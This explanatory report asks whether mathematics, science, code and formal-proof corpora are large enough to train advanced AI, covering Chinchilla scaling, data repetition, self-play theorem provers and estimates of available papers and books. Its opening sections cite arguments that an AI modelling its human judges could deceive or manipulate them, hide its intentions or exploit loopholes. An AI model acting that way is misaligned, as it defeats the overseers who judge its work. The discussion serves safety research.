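# Are mathematical, scientific and code corpora large enough to train advanced AI?

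## What a restricted corpus is and what compute-optimal training requires

Large language models learn mostly from ordinary human writing, such as web pages, news, fiction, forums and conversation. Some proposals for safer AI would instead train a system on a restricted corpus, which contains only mathematics, science, code or formal proofs (proofs in a language that a program can check). The obvious worry is that there may not be enough of this material to learn from.

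### Why leave people out

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described one version of the idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes, to check that it never considers anything else. The motive is that a model without a detailed picture of human behavior would be much less able to deceive people. Hubinger did not present this as a full solution. If developed far enough, the best STEM systems would probably still acquire goals that put them at odds with humans, and the hope is only that the absence of human modeling makes this easier to prevent. A system that is safe because it never thinks about humans also cannot help anyone align other systems with them.

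Hubinger drew the motive from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay that argues for more safety research on systems that do not model people. Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit network, which human judges then review and approve. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, the judges' approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If the system also has a good model of the judges, it may have found a design that merely looks good to them, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant add that an accurate psychological model makes it easier to hide intentions, find overlooked loopholes and manipulate people.

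Hubinger discussed whether such a system is feasible separately, under the heading of training competitiveness, meaning whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. For STEM AI, his answer depends on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics, and he cited theorem proving and protein folding as signs of progress. He did not estimate how much data was available, which is unsurprising because he was writing in May 2020, two years before the result that made data a central constraint on training.

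### Three degrees of restriction

How much text is available depends on how strictly one reads "only mathematics, science and code". Three readings cover most of the range:

1. Formal proofs only. The corpus holds theorems and proofs in languages such as Lean or Isabelle, and nothing else.
2. Proofs plus code. This adds the source code of ordinary software.
3. Proofs, code, papers and textbooks. This adds technical prose, and with it most of what people have written down about science.

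People wrote nearly all of this material, and it contains information about them. Scientists write papers to persuade reviewers, and some sciences, such as psychology and economics, study people directly. Code contains comments, variable names and error messages that people wrote for each other. Even a library of formal proofs reflects which theorems its contributors found interesting. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that tasks as abstract as puzzles still carry information about whoever designed them. They also suggest that if modeling humans is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, which favors the strictest reading. But the readings are nested, so tightening the restriction can only shrink the corpus, and the version with the strongest safety rationale is also the smallest.

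### Tokens, parameters, FLOP, loss and epochs

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, one token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, though the count for the same text varies with the model and the language. At that ratio, a book of 75,000 words is about 100,000 tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the amount of computing used in a training run is usually measured in total FLOP.

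Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured on text the model has not seen. A loss of 1.97, for example, corresponds to about the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. An epoch is one full pass of training over the corpus, so a run of four epochs processes each token four times, and a run of less than one epoch uses only part of the corpus.

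### The Chinchilla law

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a large model on less data and training a smaller one on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) worked out how to make that choice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't learn as much and larger ones used so much compute per token that they could be trained on only a little data. The model with the lowest loss is the compute-optimal model for that budget.

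They summarized the results in a formula, which researchers call the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test it:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. $E$ is the loss due to the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove because the next word is rarely certain. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added because the model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added because it was trained on too little text. Increasing $N$ reduces only the first of these terms, and increasing $D$ reduces only the second.

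The cost side is simpler:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If training compute $C$ is fixed, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best split increases model size and training tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. By this ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model such as Chinchilla needs $20 \times 70$ billion $= 1.4$ trillion tokens, and training it takes $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Chinchilla's predecessor, Gopher, used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens, close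 to one token per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much a shortage of data raises the loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*, getting $E = 1.8172$ for the floor, $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$ for model size, and $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ for data. With Chinchilla's model size and data, the penalty for limited size is 0.081 and the penalty for limited data is 0.075, for a loss of 1.97. The two penalties are nearly equal, as one would expect near the compute-optimal balance of size and data. If the whole corpus held only 140 billion tokens, a tenth as much, and training went through it once, the data penalty would rise to 0.175. A bigger model would reduce only the size penalty, so even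 an infinitely large one would have a loss of 1.99, slightly worse than Chinchilla's.

One should not lean on that comparison too hard. The margin is about 1%, and the calculation sits exactly where the formula is weakest. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it errs by several percent when model size and data are most out of balance, because in reality the two interact. Their replacement formula couples the two penalties, but it keeps the feature that matters for a restricted corpus: with the data fixed, adding parameters lowers the loss only as far as a floor that the data sets. (The constants above also come from general text. Code or mathematics would have its own.)

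### Compute grows with the square of the data

Suppose a developer always trains at $r$ tokens per parameter. Then $N = D/r$, and the cost formula becomes

$$C \approx 6 \cdot \frac{D}{r} \cdot D = \frac{6D^2}{r}$$

At $r = 20$ this is $C \approx 0.3D^2$. The projections that Hoffmann and colleagues published for larger models show the pattern:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
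|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | $1.21 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | $1.23 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | $3.85 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | $1.30 \times 10^{28}$ |

Compute-optimal training on ten times as many tokens takes about a hundred times the compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) supports this relation. It derives that model size grows with the square root of compute, and finds the same growth in both Chinchilla's runs and a later, separate collection. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their experiment on code from GitHub, they again found that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate.

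Compute-optimal training requires data to grow only with the square root of compute, which mostly helps a restricted corpus. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that tracks the field, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, that requires about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. A corpus ten times larger supports a hundred times more compute, which is a little under three years of growth at that pace. An estimate of the stock that is wrong by a factor of two therefore moves the date when the data runs short by less than a year.

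### How firm is the figure of 20?

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters by three methods. Two gave roughly 20, but the constants they published from the third implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the original runs from a published chart, fitted the formula again and got about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 when they reran the fit under each reading.

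That settles what Chinchilla's own data imply, but not the best ratio for every model. Videau and colleagues report that the best ratios given by their formula and the Chinchilla law diverge as compute grows, differing a hundredfold at frontier scale, and that their formula follows the measured trend more closely. Rearranging the equation above gives $D = \sqrt{rC/6}$, so at a given compute budget a hundredfold error in the ratio produces only a tenfold error in the number of tokens. The earlier disagreement between 20 and 70 changes the number of tokens by less than a factor of two. Code, mathematics and scientific prose may each have a different best ratio, and the square root would reduce the effect of those differences too.

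It also matters whether a corpus is measured in tokens or bytes. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained nearly a thousand models on the same kind of text, split into tokens of different lengths. The best number of tokens per parameter changed with token length, while the best number of bytes (roughly, characters) stayed close to 60 per parameter. A common tokenizer packs about 4.57 bytes of English into a token, so 60 bytes is about 13 tokens, though they count parameters more narrowly than Hoffmann and colleagues did. A tokenizer that cuts formulas or program code more finely than English prose will make a technical corpus look larger, because it produces more tokens than it would from the same number of bytes of prose.

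Developers now train well past 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists Llama 3-70B at 214 and Qwen2.5-72B at 248. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is deliberate, because a small model trained on far more than the compute-optimal amount of data is cheaper to run. Going from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter takes ten times the data for a fixed model size, and about three times for a fixed compute budget. The rule of 20 gives the amount of data that minimizes loss for a given training budget, so a developer who also cares about running costs will look for more. A developer short of data can instead train a larger model on less data, though this uses compute somewhat less efficiently.

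All of these figures count fresh tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that their runs covered less than one epoch, and that their results hold across datasets only under that condition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the law for treating every training token as unique, when developers short of good text train on it several times. The paper names mathematics and code among the fields where the shortage is worst, with datasets often orders of magnitude smaller than the available compute could process. Repeated tokens help less than new ones, but they do help, so 20 fresh tokens per parameter is best read as the amount needed if no data is reused.

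## Three views on whether restricted corpora are large enough

Few researchers have asked whether mathematics, science and code alone contain enough text to train an advanced system. They have mostly argued about what to do when compute outgrows the total supply of text. One can infer three views of restricted corpora from that work, though most of it concerns language models in general and only some deals with code or mathematics.

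### The corpora are too small

The pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. People have written a few trillion tokens of usable mathematics, science and code at most.
2. That stock grows slowly, while the compute that developers spend on training grows severalfold a year.
3. Compute-optimal training needs data to grow with the square root of compute, and code needs more data per parameter than ordinary text does.
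4. So a developer limited to this stock soon has compute that it can't put to good use, and its models fall behind those of developers who train on everything.

The conclusion is that a team that restricts its data would lose whatever lead it had, a worry Hubinger discussed under competitiveness. The team could still train a language model, since Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and a few trillion are therefore clearly enough for some model.

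*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while compute spent on pre-training grows fourfold. By the square-root rule, the data needed doubles each year, so the ratio of data needed to web text available nearly doubles. Corpora of code and papers may well grow faster than web text, but they would have to double every year to keep up.

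Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) come closest to studying a restricted corpus in *Scaling Laws for Code*, for which they trained models on code alone. They had expected code models to stop benefiting from extra parameters sooner than ordinary language models do, but larger models kept improving. Code also turned out to be "more data-hungry", needing more tokens per parameter. They attribute this to repetition in code, since a model learns the common patterns early and then needs a lot more text to find anything new. They say most prominent code models have 32 billion parameters or fewer because there isn't enough good code to train bigger ones properly, and also because tools such as code completion need fast replies and therefore small models. Their experiments do not separate these two reasons, so the small size of code models is only partial evidence of scarcity.

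Lovelace and colleagues mention mathematics and code as background to their experiments on web text. Those experiments add to the pessimistic case by testing one response to a data shortage, which is to train on the same data again. Each extra pass did more damage than the one before, and larger models overfitted sooner. If that holds for technical text, repetition would do the most harm to the models of developers with the most compute, who also have the most reason to repeat their data.

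A restricted corpus also rules out mixing in ordinary text, which developers often do when they are short of code. Luo and colleagues found that this lowered the loss on code for small models with little code to learn from, but that larger models did worse with the same mixtures than with pure code. Excluding ordinary text may therefore do little harm to an advanced system, at least in predicting code.

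### A small corpus can go a long way

The optimistic reply is that the pessimists are economizing on the wrong thing:

1. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter assumes that compute is scarce and that training uses each token once.
2. For a restricted corpus, data is scarce and compute is comparatively plentiful, so developers should spend compute to learn more from each token.
3. They can do this by repeating the corpus, by regularization (techniques that discourage a model from memorizing its examples) and by ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models.
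4. So a corpus can support a much more capable system than a count of its tokens would suggest.

Vladimir Nesov argued for training on the same data repeatedly in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024), a post about ordinary text. He relied on experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023). As he reads them, about five passes over a dataset work nearly as well as five times as much fresh text, and about fifteen still work tolerably. Nesov then supposed that developers could find 100 trillion tokens of worthwhile text and train on them 20 times. That would be enough data for a training run with about 10,000 times the compute of the original GPT-4.

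Compute grows with the square of the data, so if twenty passes counted as twenty times the data, a corpus could support 400 times as much compute. Nesov guesses that repetition also doubles the best number of tokens per parameter, which reduces the factor to 200. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, training compute would increase by that factor in a little over three years. The factor of 200 is still an overestimate, because models learn less from later passes than from earlier ones. For a restricted corpus, the factor would also apply to a few trillion tokens rather than 100 trillion.

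Nesov has another point in favor of small corpora. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, training twice on a filtered half of a dataset gave better results than training once on all of it. But the filter selected web pages by how well a model could predict them, and selecting by subject may not work as well.

Kim and colleagues ask how well a model could do with a fixed amount of data and unlimited compute. They acknowledge that plain repetition eventually fails, because the loss starts to rise with too many passes or too many parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula does not include this rise, and they excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it. Kim and colleagues' remedy is to combine ensembles of large models with much stronger weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls the parameters toward zero. They estimate that this matches the usual recipe with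 about a fifth of the data. The usual recipe already includes repetition, so this saving is in addition to any from repetition.

That estimate extrapolates to infinite compute from small models trained on 200 million tokens of web text, a dataset far smaller than a corpus of trillions. Kim and colleagues report a larger saving on mathematics, but they were further training an existing model, which did not have to learn everything from the mathematics. Still, the general direction seems right. Even Lovelace and colleagues, whose results are part of the pessimistic case, find that strong weight decay removes about 70% of the overfitting penalty in their formula.

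### Counting human tokens is the wrong measure

A third group agrees that human text is running out and thinks it doesn't much matter:

1. Human writing on mathematics, code and science has little left to teach the strongest systems, and it can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. In some fields a program can check answers. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a computer can run code to see whether it works.
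3. A system that proposes answers and learns from the ones that pass makes its own correct examples. It can make as many as its compute allows, and harder ones as it improves.
4. So the human corpus only has to get the system started, and its size does not limit how far the system can go.

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) states this view most fully. Both researchers are known for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They write that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough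 models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) had listed training data as one of two limits on earlier systems. Silver is not a neutral source on AlphaProof, because he co-wrote the paper on it, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues' *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Other builders of theorem provers reason similarly. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, call the lack of good training data a fundamental challenge. They argue that a prover that practices on a fixed list of problems soon stops improving because it finds too few correct proofs to learn from. They propose self-play, in which one model invents statements that are just within reach and another tries to prove them. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) takes the success of this method as a sign that AI systems can overcome data scarcity by setting their own tasks.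 Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, tested a more extreme form of the idea with Minimo, an agent that started with only axioms. It learned to pose and prove harder statements, though only in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, derive a condition under which such a process would not run out of new theorems to prove. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them when any prover of a given type would succeed on both at nearly the same rate. The conjecturing model steps at random from theorem to linked theorem, and the prover trains on the theorems that model reaches. Suppose that for every finite group of theorems, at least some fixed share of the members' links lead outside the group. Then, if training on a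 sample of theorems also teaches the prover to handle similar ones, the number it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Real mathematics may not be so well connected, since some fields may be joined only by a few difficult ideas.

The number of theorems is also a poor guide to what a system has learned. Chen and Li point out that a prover could collect endless variants of the same arithmetic problem, and that conjecturing models tend to produce statements that are complicated but not deep. *LeanConjecturer* reports that conjectures in Dong and Ma's system clustered around a few topics even when the starting statements were diverse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests why this is hard to fix. In a game, or when the theorem to prove is given, the reward comes from outside. Mathematicians also have to choose what to prove, and rewarding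 novelty alone works badly because only some new statements are interesting.

Perhaps for this reason, researchers still use human-written mathematics. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a prover whose machine-made training data starts from existing mathematics datasets and competition problems, which a program translates into formal language.

Investors have backed this view. Silver left Google DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and is committed to reinforcement learning. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in it, describes the aim as systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data". Sutton has also cofounded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to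 Start It Again*, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". This seems to conflict with the work on provers, since Chen and Li describe self-play as a way of generating synthetic data. The disagreement may be partly about terminology. Silver and Sutton object to fixed procedures for producing data, which a stronger system outgrows, whereas self-play is meant to get harder as the prover improves. But Sutton and Javed also hold that the world is far more complex than any simulator, which counts against training a system only in simulation.

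None of these people is proposing a restricted corpus for safety, and Silver and Sutton's plan for extending the method beyond mathematics could defeat the purpose of one. They want rewards that come from measurable results in the world. Some of their examples, such as the strength of a simulated material, would suit a STEM system. Others, such as a user's heart rate, exam results or reported enjoyment of a cake, would teach a system about people.

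### Where the views part

A developer could combine these views by training for several epochs on a small corpus with strong regularization and then letting the system practice against a proof checker. The three camps disagree about four things that determine whether that would be enough.

1. The size of the stock. Estimates depend on what one lets in: all public code or only code with a permissive license, papers and textbooks or only proofs. These choices matter a lot to anyone who is relying on human text, and much less to those who expect the system to make its own data.

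2. The size of the demand. The best number of tokens per parameter for code may be several times the usual 20. There is also the question of how low the loss has to be, which no scaling law can answer. The pessimistic argument takes the largest general models as its standard. A system that only has to prove theorems or write programs might need much less compute than they do, in which case one could grant that the data is scarce and still deny that it is too scarce.

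3. The value of repetition without general text. Developers can repeat a small technical corpus within mixture training, where fresh general text fills the rest of the budget. A restricted corpus requires single-source training, in which the whole corpus repeats. Kim and colleagues and Lovelace and colleagues did repeat whole corpora, but of web text. If code is as repetitive as Luo and colleagues believe, further passes over it may be worth less, though that is a guess.

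4. The reach of machine-made data. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* applies self-play to following instructions as well as to mathematics and coding, but it starts from a Llama model that had already learned from human text. Formal proofs, the smallest of the restricted corpora, have the most reliable checker. Code has tests, which catch many faults but not all. For most of empirical science the only real check is an experiment, so a developer who wants a system that can do chemistry or biology either has to run experiments or go back to counting tokens.

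## How many tokens of papers, textbooks and mathematical text exist

Pessimists assume that people have written at most a few trillion tokens of usable technical text. For prose, one can check this by multiplying the number of papers and books by their average length, or by adding up what dataset builders have collected. Multiplying gives one to two trillion tokens for research papers, and far more for books on all subjects. Adding up the datasets gives anything from under 100 billion to about a trillion tokens, depending mainly on how strictly one treats copyright.

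### Multiplying papers by length

A 2024 estimate on the blog Educating Silicon goes like this:

1. An earlier study put the number of English-language papers on the web in 2014 at 114 million. English papers make up 75 to 90% of most fields, so there were about 140 million papers in all.
2. Researchers have since published 4 to 5 million papers a year, which brings the total to about 180 million in 2024.
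3. The average paper has about 4,500 words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 6,000 tokens.

Multiplying these gives

$$180 \text{ million} \times 6{,}000 \approx 1.1 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

This covers every language. If 75% of papers are in English, the English ones hold about 0.8 trillion tokens.

Assuming the same average length, new papers add 24 to 30 billion tokens a year, or about 2.5% of the stock. That is no faster than the 3% annual growth that Kim and colleagues cite for web text. At this rate the literature takes nearly 30 years to double, while demand for tokens at the frontier more than doubles every year, so new papers do almost nothing to relieve a shortage.

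### How good are the inputs?

The average length is the easiest input to check, because several groups have counted tokens in real papers. *SciLaD* (Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) contains 11 million English papers that average about 6,200 tokens, close to the assumed 6,000. But it omits equations and the bodies of tables, so complete papers would be longer.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built the Common Pile v0.1, a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its largest set of papers comes from peS2o, a cleaned collection of open-access research, and averages about 7,500 tokens per paper. Papers from PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical research, average 9,600 tokens. Those from arXiv, a site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, average 16,000.

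*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual collection of open text, reports totals that work out to 14,600 tokens per scientific document, compared with about 6,000 under the blog's assumptions. Its documents are longer, averaging about 7,700 words where the blog assumes 4,500, partly because they include theses as well as papers. Its tokenizer also splits the text more finely, into 1.9 tokens per word rather than 1.33.

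All these samples probably overstate the length of a typical paper. Openly licensed papers are mostly recent, and peS2o drops papers below a minimum length, whereas the 180 million papers include old ones and brief notes. At 7,500 tokens per paper, the total would be 1.35 trillion tokens, and at 9,600 it would be 1.7 trillion. The blog's figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but probably not by more than a factor of two.

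The number of papers is harder to check. Langlais and colleagues mention the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a 2020 catalog of 81.1 million English articles. The blog's figures imply 135 million English papers in 2024. The two numbers are compatible, since any catalog misses some papers and more have been published since 2020, but this is a weak test.

### What dataset builders have collected

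A developer who wants clear permission to use every document can start with the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues list 273.9 billion tokens for peS2o, but this counts six passes over the same papers in one of their training runs. Dividing by the number of passes gives 45.7 billion unique tokens. PubMed Central adds 36.8 billion, and arXiv papers and abstracts add 5.5 billion, for a total of about 88 billion. (They appear to have converted file sizes at a flat four bytes per token, so these figures are approximate.)

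The scientific part of Common Corpus is about three times as large, at 281 billion tokens in 19.2 million documents. Some of the gap is due to its finer tokenizer. At 1.33 tokens per word, the same text would come to about 196 billion tokens. A bigger reason is OpenAlex, an open catalog of scientific documents that supplied 192 billion of the 281 billion tokens. Langlais and colleagues used its license records to pick out open papers, but Kandpal and colleagues left OpenAlex out because those records are often wrong. They worry about "license laundering", where someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a license that its owner never granted.

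Foppiano and colleagues built SciLaD from papers that were free to read, without requiring open licenses. They lost much of the text, mostly while downloading and cleaning it, and the final dataset has 68.7 billion tokens, fewer than the Common Pile.

The largest scientific collection is a set of PDFs that the Allen Institute for AI gathered to train an open language model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million unique PDFs. After cleaning, 101 million English documents remained, with 972 billion tokens. That total is close to the blog's estimate for all papers in existence, but only by coincidence. The crawler did not bypass paywalls, and Unpaywall, an index of free papers, lists only a little over 50 million in all languages, so about half of the documents, and perhaps more, must be something other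 than papers, such as theses, reports, lecture notes and manuals. Many of these would still suit a restricted corpus, but a developer would have to sort them.

Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes an even larger collection, with over 3 trillion tokens of PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025) reports 475 million documents in 1,733 languages. Most of this is general text, since PDFs from the open web include government papers and company reports. A tokenized copy of the English educational part, *finepdfs edu 32*, omits about a fifth of the documents and contains 90.8 billion tokens. That figure may be a better guide to how much of FinePDFs a restricted corpus could use, though educational text is not necessarily scientific.

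### Where the rest goes

Paywalls account for the largest loss. Unpaywall lists about 50 million free papers, which is only 28% of the total if 180 million papers exist. Educating Silicon notes that shadow libraries, which distribute copyrighted works without permission, hold about 100 million papers. At 6,000 tokens each, these contain 0.6 trillion tokens, which are easy to obtain but legally risky to use. A developer with enough money could instead recover part of the loss by buying access from publishers.

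Papers that are free to read are not always licensed for reuse. Foppiano and colleagues could identify no license for 54% of the articles they gathered, and judged only about a third to be clearly reusable. On arXiv, Kandpal and colleagues found open licenses for only about 321,000 of more than 2.4 million papers, or 13%. A dataset's license may also cover only the compilation, leaving each document's copyright with its author.

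The openly licensed share is growing, however. Kandpal and colleagues found that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. If the same were true of papers, the openly licensed stock would double in about five years, or grow roughly 15% a year. Most of the collection by size is code, so the rate for papers could be quite different. Even 15% is far below the growth in demand, and some of that growth in stock would come from authors choosing open licenses more often, which makes more papers usable without adding to the total.

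Downloading and cleaning remove much of what is left. Foppiano and colleagues began with 37.5 million index entries that had a link to a PDF. About 6 million downloads failed because of broken links or restrictions on publishers' sites. With papers from other archives, they had 35.3 million documents in a structured format, of which about 20 million were in English. Filtering for quality and removing duplicates cut these to 11 million, about 8% of the estimated 135 million English papers.

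Some PDFs are also lost because old links stop working. Common Crawl cuts off large files, so Hugging Face tried to download 303 million PDFs again from their original links. It recovered 162 million, of which 137 million were valid.

Extracting text from PDFs is especially hard in mathematics and science. A PDF records where to draw each character on the page but usually doesn't record which characters form a sentence, a table or an equation. Fast extraction programs handle ordinary paragraphs well but garble formulas, so Foppiano and colleagues removed the formulas. Removing them from a mathematics paper leaves mostly the surrounding prose.

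Vision models, which read an image of the page, do better. Foppiano and colleagues considered one that takes 3.25 seconds per page, but decided it was too slow for their 500 million pages. One graphics processor would need about 50 years to process them. That is a lot for an academic group, but a large AI company using many processors could finish in a few hours or days. The Allen Institute ran a vision model on its PDFs. So well-funded developers can recover most of this text, though Hugging Face warns that such models sometimes invent names, tables or whole pages, and these errors are hard to detect.

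Duplicates matter less for papers than for web pages. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* removed 75% of web documents as duplicates, but only 2.3% of the academic PDFs. However, the same paper can appear in arXiv, PubMed Central, peS2o and a PDF crawl, so the totals above overlap heavily and can't be added together.

### Textbooks, other books and patents

Books could contain far more tokens than papers. Educating Silicon assumes 90,000 words per book, or 120,000 tokens, so one book has about as many tokens as 20 papers. On that basis, the 40 million books that Google has scanned contain 4.8 trillion tokens, and the 31 million in the largest shadow libraries contain just under 4 trillion. All the books ever published, about 180 million titles, would contain 21 trillion.

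These totals cover all subjects, and most books are novels, histories and other general text. The blog doesn't give the share of technical books, and this share is the largest uncertainty in the estimate. If it were one in ten, which is only a guess, the shadow libraries would hold about 0.4 trillion tokens of technical books and the world about 2 trillion. Technical books might then hold more text than all research papers, but they are hard to use because most are in copyright.

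The Common Pile has about 4 billion tokens from openly licensed textbooks, less than a twentieth of what open papers provide. LibreTexts, a catalog of over 3,000 open textbooks, supplies 0.9 billion. The Directory of Open Access Books, which lists academic books on all subjects, supplies 3 billion, and two smaller sources add less than 0.2 billion.

Old books add little, even though their copyright has expired. Common Corpus has 886 billion tokens of public-domain books and newspapers, but these are general text. The Common Pile also includes the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a scanned collection on natural history. Kandpal and colleagues began with 96 gigabytes of its text and removed pages with too many scanning errors, among other filters. That left 35 gigabytes, or about 8.9 billion tokens.

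Patents are the easiest technical text to obtain. Educating Silicon puts the patents and applications in Google's database at about 0.2 trillion tokens. US patents are in the public domain, and the Common Pile has about 165 billion unique tokens of them, so dataset builders have already gathered most of what that estimate allows for. (Common Corpus lists 200 billion tokens from the same office, but describes them as records of the office's actions between 2019 and 2022.)

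Patents describe real inventions in detail, but in repetitive legal language. Kandpal and colleagues trained on only a quarter of the patent text in their dataset but went through most of the papers six times, so they evidently valued a token of patent text much less than a token from a paper.

### Mathematical text

Most mathematical text comes from arXiv or web pages. For arXiv, dataset builders can avoid extracting formulas from PDFs by using the papers' LaTeX source files, which contain every formula as text. The Olmo 3 data includes 21.4 billion tokens of arXiv text in this form, from papers up to April 2023.

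Gupta (2026) trained a small model on arXiv papers in mathematics, computer science, statistics and parts of physics, and reports a corpus of 52 billion tokens. Probably only about 21 billion of these are unique arXiv text, almost exactly the amount in Olmo 3. Gupta reports about 200 gigabytes of tokenized data but only 80 gigabytes of cleaned arXiv papers. A table of sources gives the papers double weight and adds 50 gigabytes of web pages, which comes to 210 gigabytes. The estimate of 21 billion assumes that the reported total was reached this way.

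Gupta also reports that the amount of usable text depended more on cleaning decisions than on the supply of raw papers. Some archives were corrupt or oddly organized. The program that checked for English sometimes rejected English papers because they contained so much notation.

The web pages in Gupta's table are OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical pages from Common Crawl. At the same number of bytes per token, its 50 gigabytes are about 13 billion tokens. Olmo 3 replaced it with FineMath 3+, which has 34.1 billion tokens from 21.4 million pages that a classifier rated as good mathematical teaching material. This is about 0.4% the size of Olmo 3's general web data. Mathematical web text is therefore scarce, but the amount depends a lot on how strict the filter is. Two later collections with looser filters, MegaMath and Nemotron-CC-Math, each exceed 100 billion tokens.

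Some of it is also conversation. OpenWebMath and FineMath select pages for their mathematical content regardless of page type, so they include threads where people ask for help, argue and thank each other. A developer who wants to exclude forums would have to filter these out, though arXiv papers contain little or no forum talk. Excluding forums would also remove Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with 22.4 billion tokens in the Common Pile, and 10.1 billion tokens of discussion among programmers on GitHub. This would lose valuable explanations, because forum answers often cover steps that papers skip.

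### Leaving out the study of people

A restricted corpus is meant to keep a system from learning much about people, so papers in medicine, psychology and the social sciences are obvious candidates for removal. Kandpal and colleagues give the number of peS2o papers in each of 23 fields, which allows a rough estimate.

Of about 6.25 million papers, 2.44 million are in medicine, 364,000 in psychology and 186,000 in economics. Adding education, business, sociology, political science, linguistics, history, law, philosophy and art brings the total to 3.81 million, but this counts some papers more than once because a paper can belong to several fields. Excluding all these fields would remove at least the 2.44 million medical papers and at most 3.81 million papers, leaving between 39% and 61%.

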